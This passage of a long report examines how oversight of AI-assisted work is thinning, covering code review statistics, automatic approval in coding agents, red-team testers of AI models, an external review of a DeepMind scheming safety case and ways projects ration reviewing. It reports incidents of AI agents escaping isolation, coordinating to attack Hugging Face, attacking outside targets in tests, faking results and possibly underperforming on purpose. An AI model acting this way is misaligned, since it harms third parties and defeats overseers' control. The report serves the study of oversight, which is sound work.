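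Careful review also became slower. Before AI use took off, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from first code change to merging. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision than others of similar size by the same author. The company's overall delays eased only because more work bypassed human reviewers.

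The effect on quality is less clear. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, usually because they caused trouble, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers also weren't especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Both findings are evidence against the idea that less human review quickly leads to worse software. The automatic reviewers may have caught the faults, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught many.

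A revert rate can also stay low because nobody has noticed the faults yet. He et al. note that their measures miss some defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and they conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies might do worse.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined projects from 224 organisations. In both early 2024 and mid-2026, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use. But by mid-2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level on this code, and were at 36% of that level on AI-assisted code. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Multiplying these figures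 suggests that a contributor's work received about as many comments as before, or slightly more. As at He and colleagues' company, reviewers seem to have spread a fairly constant amount of attention over much more code.

People were least likely to review pull requests from the 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of them. They reviewed about half of these in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end of the period studied, although the fall was smaller among projects active throughout. Some AI researchers have largely stopped reading code themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

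### Who gains influence when people stop checking

None of these studies tracks who gains power as human review thins. The possibilities below are inferences from how the systems work.

The few people who still read the code could become more important. At He and colleagues' company, a few reviewers handled a very large volume of reviews, and the paper cites earlier research in which AI-assisted programming left maintenance to a shrinking pool of experienced developers. They may be as hard to replace as a forum's busiest moderator. But their knowledge gives them little control if the company can bypass them, as He and colleagues' company increasingly did.

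Automatic approval strengthens the position of whoever writes the approval rules. Late in the study, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically, with AI review, and a single rule about which ones qualify can settle thousands of cases. In Claude Code, an administrator can choose the default mode for a whole organisation, disable auto mode or add actions that it must never allow. One customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Managers who were already in charge mostly make these choices, so power may not pass to anyone new, but fewer people would be able to object to decisions on individual cases.

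By June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had created a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The supplier chooses the default mode, which matters most for people who never change their settings.

In auto mode, Anthropic supplies both the agent and the automatic reviewer that checks it. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, so it probably gains commercially when the reviewer lets work continue. It would also suffer if the reviewer approved a disastrous action, and nothing in these sources suggests that it has made the reviewer too lenient. Customers can switch auto mode off or have a person check the most important changes, and Anthropic recommends human review for changes to live systems.

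A supplier could also weaken oversight without meaning to. Thousands of human approvers make different mistakes, so one company may catch what another misses. If the companies all rely on one supplier's automatic reviewer, a type of dangerous command that it fails to recognise could get through at all of them.

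## Red-team rosters and outside reviewers of AI models

Companies that rely on one supplier's automatic reviewer also rely on whoever tested it before release. Some of those testers work for the supplier, and the supplier usually decides which outsiders to invite, what to show them and how long they have for testing.

### How developers find testers

In 2023 OpenAI invited experts to join a standing network that it could call on to test different models. It wanted chemists, lawyers, psychologists and people from many other fields, and didn't require experience with AI. Its criteria included a passion for improving AI safety and no conflicts of interest.

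Members work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI pays them for the time they spend on projects, which could be as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI chooses whom to invite to each project, so a member who does no testing for a year may have lost interest or may not have been invited.

Developers also use employees, contractors and public competitions, such as a 2023 event at the hacker convention DEF CON. Some run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. They rely on research organisations and government institutes for the most specialised tests.

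### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, describes work by five named outside testers and four unnamed firms.

| Tester | What it examined | Access or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Whether the model attacks outside targets or sabotages safety research | Simulated systems, with no real network access |
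| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, two of them with the model's reasoning visible |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and safeguards | Several versions, including one without the usual biological refusals |
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Isolated systems without internet access |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to instructions hidden in outside content | A version with safeguards switched on |
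| Four private firms | Jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards | Feedback on which safeguard had blocked an attempt |

Two of these testers also appear in an Anthropic system card, which lists external testing by the UK institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. Another Anthropic system card lists red teaming with CAISI, the UK institute's American counterpart. The UK institute also tested the earlier GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These documents cover too few models to show how concentrated the whole field is, but some of the same testers appear at competing companies.

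Apollo had three days to look for deception and found little misbehaviour, but the model's reasoning often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the limited time, its results were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

Some outsiders work from published documents, so they need neither an invitation nor access. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how transparent and verifiable the system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. Such reviewers can't find a flaw that the developer left out of the documents.

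### Do testers stay?

There seem to be no published figures on how long AI red teamers stay or why they leave. The nearest evidence comes from bug bounties for ordinary software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) found that people who keep searching the same software for bugs face quickly falling returns and tend to move to newly launched bounty programmes.

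Suppose a product has 100 flaws, each worth a $500 bounty, and a tester finds 30% of the remaining ones each month. She earns $15,000 in the first month, $10,500 in the second and about $7,350 in the third. If a bounty opens on a similar product after the first month, she can earn $15,000 again by switching. She would leave even if she enjoyed the work and had no complaint about the workload.

Bounties can also concentrate earnings, because they usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. If one person searches full-time and ten equally skilled people each put in a tenth of the hours, the full-time searcher will report about half of the flaws first.

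AI testers may have more reason to stay with one developer, since each new model can bring new flaws, but the flaws may become harder to find. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for OpenAI's previous model to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. New attacks might work better, but testers paid per success would earn much less for repeating the old ones, while those paid for their time would earn the same.

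Automation may also reduce the need for human testers. OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, excluding computing for the attacking models. Its internal red teamers could also see the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outside users can't. If the number of outside testers falls, it could therefore be because machines or employees are replacing them rather than because they are exhausted.

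### The strain of imagining harm

A red teamer may have to think like a violent extremist, get a model to produce something horrible, record it and start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this differs from moderating a forum because the tester helps create the harmful material.

Pendse and colleagues compared red teaming with four other jobs, without surveying red teamers themselves. Actors also play malicious characters, therapists deal with other people's suffering, conflict photographers document it, and content moderators look at one disturbing item after another. The researchers then looked for ways that people in those jobs protect themselves, such as talking about a role with colleagues afterwards.

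Their direct evidence comes from earlier interviews by Zhang and colleagues and from press accounts. Some red teamers described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent these effects. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. The reaction was weaker but still present when they communicated with the character only by text.

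Some of the evidence is encouraging. Anthropic measured the well-being of participants in one of its red-teaming studies and found that they felt positive about their tasks. People who spend a few hours on a study may react differently from those who produce disturbing material every day. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the empirical research on psychological effects as sparse, and nobody seems to know how common serious distress is.

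Zhang and colleagues also found that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. If that made them leave, a developer could lose its best testers first. But none of this research followed testers over time, so it can't show whether distressed people leave.

Managers sometimes change the roster themselves. One participant in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practice, described managers moving men off the testing of pornographic content, partly because they thought it could harm the men's physical health. Women gradually took over all of this work, so the most unpleasant testing fell to one group even if the total number of testers did not change. Most companies in the study offered no formal psychological support, and testers relied on one another.

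Many red teamers are contractors, and confidentiality agreements can discourage them from speaking about their work. That makes it harder for them to ask together for better conditions and for researchers to find out why people quit.

### How a developer can shape its testers without meaning to

Unless a law requires an audit, a developer can usually decline to re-invite a tester. Suppose it starts with 40 outside testers. Half are quick, and half are slower because they often raise problems that could delay a release. For each new model, the developer re-invites 90% of the quick testers and 70% of the slow ones, because the slow ones are harder to fit into the schedule. After six models, about 11 quick testers and two slow ones remain. The slow testers' share falls from half to 18%, although nobody has softened a finding or acted in bad faith.

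A developer also has good reasons to want critical testers. If they find a jailbreak before release, the developer can fix it before attackers use it. The incentive is weaker for findings that have no quick fix or would cast doubt on the whole release.

OpenAI published unwelcome results about GPT-6 Astra. In the UK institute's simulations, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. This is evidence that outside testing doesn't only produce praise. But readers can't tell which other tests a developer considered and didn't commission.

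The developer can also influence a result by defining what counts as success. The four private firms that tested for OpenAI found no jailbreaks that met its criteria, which depended on its own policies and on how much ability the model kept after the jailbreak. The second criterion is sensible, because a jailbroken model that can't do anything useful is less dangerous, but a different definition might have produced a different count. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. The two results concern different models, so they don't show that the private firms were less thorough.

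### Why developers invite the same people back

OpenAI says it has longstanding relationships with the four firms. Over several releases, testers learn its policies and safeguards and improve their attacks. If a testing period lasts three days and a new team needs two to learn how the system works, it has one day left for testing, while a returning team has all three. Short testing periods therefore favour returning teams, even if the developer would like to invite new ones.

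Experienced red teams may come to share blind spots. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with ten in common. If they worked independently and all flaws were equally easy to find, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. But if both teams use similar methods and 14 of their findings overlap, the estimate falls to about 21, which is the number they have found. The developer would conclude that almost no flaws remained, when the teams might have looked in the same places.

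Inviting some newcomers to each round of testing, alongside experienced testers, would reduce this risk. OpenAI similarly said in 2023 that it would emphasise new perspectives in later rounds.

### Investigating an incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They describe what they learned there in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

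OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed its seven questions with the investigators. The investigation did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how effective its planned fixes would be. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, and the investigators could not run the main model involved. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of another model to analyse the records. That model had driven about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators warned that it made mistakes, might even have misled them, and tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

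OpenAI was also generous in some respects. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, which let them examine 1,300 agent records instead of about 285. Wijk and colleagues say this greatly improved their understanding, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. Their praise may be deserved, but it may also show how much they depended on OpenAI, since they could hardly have done the work without its cooperation.

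A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that the company also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings.

METR wants broader access, including to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. If three people spent six days investigating each, that would take almost 800 person-days, not counting the write-ups. METR proposes deep investigations only for the worst cases, but even those could occupy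 much of a small pool of investigators.

### What outsiders found in a Google DeepMind safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer doesn't want. The company reasoned that a model would need both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

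Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their review of the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They read the case separately before discussing it, so that the first person to give an opinion wouldn't influence the others. They then looked for ways the model could cause harm, tried to find a flaw in each step of the argument, and wrote three arguments for the opposite conclusion.

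The reviewers challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. Two software failures caused severe harm without anyone hiding anything. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

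The second example is weaker than the first, because the reviewers set their threshold for severe financial harm at $1 billion. Both examples were also accidents, and a saboteur would still have to get a harmful change past the checks in place. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can be enough to cause severe harm.

They also judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. For example, DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

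Much of the reviewers' difficulty came from missing information. They needed to know:

- whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research;
- what counted as severe harm;
- which tools and safeguards were part of the system;
- whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees;
- what would make the safety case expire.

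DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. Barrett and colleagues point out that with closer contact they could have returned the case early and asked for the missing parts instead of reconstructing them. Closer contact would therefore have reduced the reviewers' work.

The reviewers applied the standard for a real deployment decision, which may be too harsh if the case was only research. They also set out to investigate the value of external review, so they had some reason to find it valuable. Readers can still check their main objections against the published argument.

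One round of review took about four person-months. At that rate, reviewing one new safety case a month would occupy four people full-time. Experienced reviewers may be scarce. The closest earlier work Barrett and colleagues knew of was METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Wijk had co-written one of those reviews only months before he investigated the incident at OpenAI.

These reviewers did not need an invitation from DeepMind, because it had published the safety case. They still worried that criticism might discourage developers from publishing more safety cases, so they took care to be constructive. Reviewers can depend on a developer's goodwill even when the developer does not pay them.

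### Drafting the EU's code of practice

Outsiders can also help write the rules for developers, but that may take months of work. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, had signed up when the European Commission opened the drafting process in September 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text.

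Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft in November. They had almost four weeks for the second, over Christmas and New Year, and almost three weeks for the third in March 2025. The Commission published the final code that July. If each draft took 20 hours to read and answer, all three would have taken a participant 60 hours. A company can assign that work to an employee, while an academic or a small charity might have to drop other work.

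The number who signed up doesn't show how many were still taking part by the third draft. To find out which groups kept taking part, someone would have to compare the original sign-up list with the people who commented on each draft.

Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission said this was because the code was mainly for providers to follow, and promised to share the minutes with other participants. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the process gave large technology companies a structural advantage. The Commission's reason is sensible, since providers know best whether a rule is practical, but participants who only read the minutes afterwards could not answer providers' objections as they were raised. Providers could therefore have had more influence than other groups even if all 1,000 participants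 had stayed to the end.

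## Measures that change who takes part

A small charity that could not spare 60 hours for the EU's drafts might have found the time if someone had paid for it. Paying people is an obvious way to keep them taking part, and scholarly journals have run some of the most careful tests of whether it works.

### Paying peer reviewers

From September 2023 to March 2024, the medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* alternated every two weeks between offering all the researchers it invited to review an article $250 for a completed review and offering them no payment. Cotton, Alam and colleagues report the outcomes of the 715 invitations in *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*.

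| | No offer | Offer of $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 301 | 414 |
| Accepted | 48% | 53% |
| Led to a completed review | 42% | 50% |
| Median time to complete a review | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality score from editors (out of 100) | 75 | 75 |

The difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The difference in completed reviews is statistically significant, though only just. Part of it arose because 94% of those who accepted with an offer of payment delivered a review, compared with 88% of those who accepted without one. Editors rated the quality of only 205 of the 333 reviews, according to Cotton, Alam and colleagues in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*.

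The extra reviews were expensive because the journal also paid people who would have reviewed for nothing. For every 100 invitations that offered payment, it paid about $12,400 and got seven or eight extra reviews, at roughly $1,640 each. An editor could get the same number of reviews by sending 18% more unpaid invitations. Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying every reviewer would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year, and they suggest payment might suit special situations such as public health emergencies.

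The trial also can't show whether the paid reviews were additional work or work taken from other journals. If a researcher has time for four reviews a year and one journal pays, she may turn down an unpaid request from another. If every journal then paid, much of the advantage would disappear.

Payment probably did little to change the mix of reviewers. Suppose a tenth of the people invited would accept any request, and the money persuades only others. That tenth would make up 21% of those who accept without an offer of payment and 19% of those who accept with one. At a journal where researchers accept 22% of invitations, the recent average in Silverchair's data, the same five-point gain would cut that group's share from 45% to 37%. *Critical Care Medicine* had an unusually willing pool to start with, so it may be a poor guide to journals that are short of reviewers.

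The difference was much larger at *Biology Open*. Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers* reports that reviewers paid $284 per review finished in 4.6 business days, compared with 38 days for unpaid ones. But some of that speed probably came from having people on call, since the journal had recruited its paid reviewers in advance and expected them to be quick, whereas *Critical Care Medicine* added money to an ordinary invitation. An earlier experiment at an economics journal, which Cotton and colleagues cite, had a result between these two, with a $100 gift card cutting the median review time by eight days.

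Academica's *Compensating peer reviewers may speed up publishing process* mentions two fears about making payment standard, that subscriptions would cost more and that reviewers would favor quantity over quality. The quality scores at *Critical Care Medicine* are mild evidence against the second. But a six-month trial can't show what happens when reviewers start to rely on the income.

People can also be paid to attend. Athens began paying citizens to attend its assembly around 400 BC. In Osborne and colleagues' model of meetings, pay reduces the burden of attending, so people with milder views start to come. A flat payment should also attract poorer citizens more than rich ones, because it replaces a larger share of their lost earnings. But paying people to attend probably doesn't make them listen to the speeches.

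### Five years of paying contributors at ESLint

ESLint is a widely used tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript code. In late 2019 it began paying the five members of its steering committee, who do most of the work on each release and also review pull requests. Each got $50 an hour, up to $1,000 a month. The cap was meant partly to save money and partly to stop people with full-time jobs from working too much. ESLint's *A year of paying contributors* (2020) reports that participation slowly increased. The evidence is weak because it covers five people and has no comparison group, but it is at least about people who review.

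A part-time job can be harder to live with than a small payment on top of an ordinary job. ESLint hired one long-standing maintainer for 20 hours a week at $5,000 a month. He had to spend much of the rest of his week looking for other income, and being partly committed to ESLint made other work harder to find. Cutting the job to 10 hours didn't help, and he gave it up within a year, though he stayed on the committee.

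In 2022 ESLint started paying outsiders too. By then it had raised the rate for committee members and reviewers to $80 an hour, but it could not pay outsiders the same way. ESLint's *Paying contributors, sponsoring projects, and more* (2022) explains that outsiders might not have tracked their hours, and that a system that relied on honest reporting would be too easy to exploit. ESLint instead set aside a monthly "contributor pool" to reward useful contributions such as code, documentation or answers to other people's questions. These payments came to $24,680 in 2025 and $51,180 in total from 2022 to 2025.

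In November 2026 ESLint ended the pool. According to *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026), by ESLint's creator, Nicholas Zakas, the reason was the difficulty of enforcing the project's decision not to pay for AI-generated work, not the expense. To identify that work, the project asked people to disclose their use of AI. Some did, but undisclosed use became harder to detect as the models improved. Other people then began to police the pool. They left comments accusing contributors of using AI, searched the monthly payment reports for suspects and privately warned Zakas about particular accounts.

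So a programme meant to bring in help had created another oversight duty, and the team was tired of it. The pool paid for output because ESLint couldn't verify hours. That worked while a good pull request was fairly reliable evidence that somebody had spent time learning how ESLint works, which a future reviewer also needs to know. The team may find an AI-generated pull request just as useful but learn nothing from it about the person who sent it.

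The pool seemed to help with recruitment for a while. Most first-time contributors had never heard of it, but ESLint credits it with attracting repeat contributions and, eventually, new team members who are still on the team. ESLint gives no numbers, and some of these contributors would surely have come back anyway.

Paying people a project already knows avoids the problem, because colleagues can tell roughly how much work they do. But this favours insiders, and it may slow the loss of current reviewers without helping to recruit new ones.

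### Making authors review

A journal or conference can also require people to review, and many large machine-learning conferences now make this a condition of submitting a paper. If every paper needs three reviews and must come with an author who will write three, the number of available reviews grows as fast as the number of papers, which a fixed team can't match. In Naito's terms, reviewers' capacity *C* is then proportional to the volume *V*, so growth alone can't exhaust it.

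The effect of a reviewing requirement depends on whether it applies per person or per paper. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers from research groups whose senior members are each named on many of them, and only 600 people are qualified to review. If the rule requires three reviews from each person, the conference gets 1,800 of the 3,000 reviews it needs. If it instead requires three reviews for each paper submitted, some people owe far more than they can do well.

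Requiring people to review should make reviewers more typical of the field than inviting them does, because indifferent people can't opt out. But including people who don't want to review also encourages disengagement. Someone who has to review to submit gains nothing from doing it carefully, and an organiser can detect a missing review much more easily than a lazy one. Penalising a bad review also usually requires someone to read and judge it, which adds to the reviewing workload.

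It also makes every reviewer a competitor of the authors they review. Suppose 1,000 papers compete for 200 places, and a reviewer gets one rejected that would have been accepted. The free place goes to one of the 800 other papers that would have been rejected. If the reviewer's own paper is among them, its chance of getting the place is about one in 800, which is hardly worth cheating for. In a small specialist track with ten papers and two places, the chance is one in eight. Organisers can reduce the temptation by having authors review papers in a different track from their own, though the reviews will be less expert.

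### Capping how many forums one person can moderate

In 2026 Reddit limited the authority one person can hold by capping each moderator at five high-traffic communities. Moderators objected that the affected forums would lose experienced labour.

How much labour a forum loses depends on how much of the work the departing moderator did. If she did a tenth of it, each of the others has to do about 11% more. The increase is far larger if she did 72%, as the busiest moderator on the news forum in Li and colleagues' sample did. But someone who moderates a dozen large forums can hardly do most of the work on all of them. The median moderator in that sample did ten seconds of logged work a day, so many of the positions people give up may have involved very little work. A moderator who can choose which five forums to keep will probably keep the ones where she does the most.

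The objection is stronger for work that the logs don't record. A moderator with ten years' experience may spend little time on a forum but be the person the others ask about a coordinated attack, because she has seen the same one elsewhere. If the cap removes her, the other moderators won't notice the loss until the next attack.

The cap limits one person's reach across a platform, so a moderator's grudge or stolen password can affect at most five large forums, though allies could still divide a larger number among themselves. It does not reduce concentration within a forum. The busiest moderator on that news forum could continue as before, and a small group can control appointments on a single forum, as happened on Croatian Wikipedia, without any member coming near the limit.

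### Easier to join, easier to remove

English Wikipedia has changed how it chooses and removes administrators. Candidates can now stand together in an election with a secret ballot, instead of each going through a public discussion. Editors can also start a petition against an administrator, and if enough people sign it, the administrator has to win fresh approval to stay.

Elections affect recruitment, which Asikin-Garmager and colleagues found to be the main weakness of the shrinking editions. If 10% of a roster leaves each year, one extra recruit a year adds ten people in the long run. But few uninterested editors blamed the selection process, so a secret ballot is more likely to help recruit eligible editors who were already interested.

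Recall addresses the last stage of the process, when a few people turn their position into lasting control. Croatian Wikipedia's policy page gave no procedure for removing an administrator. Recall also makes it less risky to appoint people generously, because a bad appointment can be undone, so recall and easier elections work well together.

Recall petitions can drive away good administrators as well as bad ones. Suppose one decision in 100 leaves somebody angry enough to sign a petition, and 25 signatures are enough. An administrator who makes 500 decisions a year angers five people that much, while one who makes 5,000 angers 50. Without a time limit, the busiest administrators would face recall, including those who take on the hardest disputes. Requiring all the signatures within a few weeks makes this much less likely, because petitioners then need many people to be angry at once.

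The threat of recall could also put off applicants who fear conflict. If recall raised yearly departures from 10% to 11%, a roster with ten recruits a year would settle at about 91 people instead of 100. One more recruit a year would bring it back to 100, so recall would need to inspire only a little extra confidence to offset the added departures.

### Choosing people at random

A lottery takes away part of the choice about whether to join that every measure so far leaves people. Courts summon jurors at random and can penalise those who ignore the summons. Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy, also usually invite people at random, but participation is voluntary and most of those invited decline.

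A random invitation therefore doesn't produce a random group. Suppose organisers write to 10,000 people, a tenth of whom have strong opinions on the subject. If 20% of that tenth accept and 4% of the others do, 200 volunteers have strong opinions and 360 don't, so people with strong opinions make up more than a third of the volunteers. Organisers usually hold a second lottery among the volunteers to match the population's age, sex and education, but this corrects for opinions only to the extent that they correlate with those traits. Organisers can also ask people for their views beforehand and reserve places accordingly. In this example, that would bring the share back to 10% if people answered honestly.

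Random invitation also makes it harder than an open meeting does for someone to fill the room with supporters, even when most people refuse. A developer in Massachusetts brought his workers to a town meeting, but he couldn't have guaranteed them places if the organisers had drawn names at random.

Many oversight duties, such as reviewing code, require skills that ordinary voters and forum members can't be expected to have. A lottery of the whole public doesn't suit these duties, but a lottery among qualified people can still decide who gets which case. If interested parties are 5% of a roster and reviewers pick their own cases, those people can take every case that affects them. If a lottery assigns three reviewers to each case, interested parties form a majority on fewer than one case in 100. The drawback is that the person who knows most about a case often won't be assigned to it.

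### Limiting how much people can submit

A project can reduce the amount it has to review instead of finding more reviewers. Since February 2026, GitHub has let maintainers accept pull requests only from collaborators (people they have already given access) or turn pull requests off altogether. In June it let them limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, and in August it extended this to all of an organisation's projects together (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

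A contributor who has reached the limit can't open another pull request until an earlier one is merged or closed. Drafts don't count, but work by an AI agent counts towards its user's limit. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (2026) argues that a limit makes contributors choose their best work, and quotes a maintainer of AutoGPT who says the limit has made the team want to review again. GitHub chose the quotations, and the post gives no figures on how queues changed.

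A limit on open pull requests is more restrictive for people whose pull requests stay open longer. With a limit of three, someone whose pull requests each stay open for six hours can submit 12 a day, while someone whose pull requests each wait three weeks for a careful review can submit one a week. Maintainers reject obvious rubbish quickly, so the limit may hold back serious contributors more than careless ones unless maintainers exempt the serious ones.

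*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* gives some idea of how much a limit could achieve. The study searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as slop. It found 1,786 from July 2024 to July 2026, with a peak of 342 in May 2026. Overall, 97.9% were closed without being merged, half of them within about six and a half hours. Maintainers closed about nine-tenths of these, and bots or the people who submitted them closed the rest.

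These 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 people, more than half of whom had sent just one. Even a rule that allowed each person only one such pull request ever, across all projects, would have stopped no more than 712 of the pull requests, or 40%. Limits that work against a few people who send dozens do little against many strangers who each send one.

The problem was also concentrated in a few projects. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* found flagged pull requests in only 76 of the 10,000 projects, and two of those 76 had 42% of them. The true numbers are higher, because many maintainers close bad work without labelling it. Still, a project that copies a strict rule from a famous project may not have the problem the rule is meant to solve.

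### Filters that judge the sender

A project that finds even one pull request per stranger too many can choose which strangers to let in. *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* (Chiang, 2026), a Chinese-language column on how projects are limiting outside contributions, reports that GitHub added automatic exemptions on 28 October. A project can let people exceed its pull request limit if their account is old enough or if it has already merged enough of their pull requests. Some projects go further and accept only people whom a trusted member has vouched for.

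Maintainers also use their own judgment about contributors. In the slop study, they cited the contributor's profile as a reason for flagging or closing 82 pull requests, and a bot did so for another 12. In 117 cases the maintainers' only reason was that the work looked AI-generated, and in 439 they gave none. The researchers warn that maintainers may be confusing AI slop with the work of inexperienced people. Only 4.1% of the contributors protested, which suggests that most flags were fair, although a discouraged beginner might well leave without arguing.

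Checking the sender is quick because nobody has to read any code, but some strangers later become reviewers. Suppose 100 strangers a month each send a project one pull request, 20 of the pull requests are good, and one in 20 of the people who send good work eventually becomes a reviewer. Each pull request takes half an hour to review. One filter rejects 90% of strangers, whatever they send. Another assesses the work and rejects 90% of the bad pull requests and 10% of the good ones.

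| Each month | Filter on the sender | Filter on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Bad pull requests turned away | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Good pull requests turned away | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Reviewing time saved | 45 hours | 37 hours |
| Future reviewers lost | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The filter on the sender saves eight more hours a month. But if a reviewer gives 20 hours a month and stays for 25 months on average, each reviewer lost would have contributed 500 hours. Losing an extra 0.8 of a reviewer each month therefore removes 400 hours of future work. With these numbers, the filter on the sender is better only if fewer than one in 1,000 people who send good work ever become reviewers.

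The loss is easy to miss because the project gains the eight hours this month and loses the 400 over the following years. Nobody will resign because of the filter, and the maintainers will probably feel better. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors most, and gives this as the reason for making the restrictions optional.

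A sender's record is also poor protection against a patient attacker. Jia Tan had sent XZ Utils useful work for more than two years before adding the backdoor, and would have passed any test based on earlier merges. Chiang makes the same point about trusted accounts in general, and argues that excluding strangers deals with the volume of contributions but doesn't solve the problem of trust.

### Filters that judge the work

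Curl keeps its pull requests open to anyone. Each one has to pass about 200 automated tests before a person looks at it, and Chiang reports that AI-generated pull requests have not been a problem there. Curl's trouble came from security reports, which no test can check in the same way. More than 15% of those used to describe a real flaw, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. A filter on the work therefore needs an easy way to recognise bad work, which many oversight duties lack.

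ESLint considers an AI-generated pull request only if it addresses a problem that the team has already agreed to fix. Maintainers can apply this rule without judging quality, and a newcomer can satisfy it on the first day. However, maintainers still need to know which pull requests are AI-generated, so the rule would be easier to enforce if it applied to everybody.

A third approach makes submitting take more effort, in a way that bothers honest people less than others. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested this on appeals from people banned from Reddit forums. Reddit requires moderators to let people appeal against a permanent ban. A user can write an angry appeal in a few seconds, but a moderator may need much longer to look up what the user did. With AppealMod, users must answer questions about their behaviour and the forum's rules before moderators see the appeal. Moderators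 then decide as usual.

The researchers ran a four-month randomised experiment on r/pics, a forum with more than 29 million members. Roughly 70% of the people who got the questions gave up, so moderators had to read only about 30% of the appeals in that group. They still granted about as many appeals as in the group with the ordinary process. More than 90% of the appeals containing abusive language never reached them.

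In Bergstrom and Gross's terms, the questions raise *c*, the cost of submitting. They deter insincere people most, because a sincere person would have had to give a moderator the same information anyway. An entry fee lacks this advantage because it deters poor people as well as people who aren't serious. However, Atreja and colleagues mention that people who fitted in on the forum MetaFilter found its $5 fee and waiting period acceptable.

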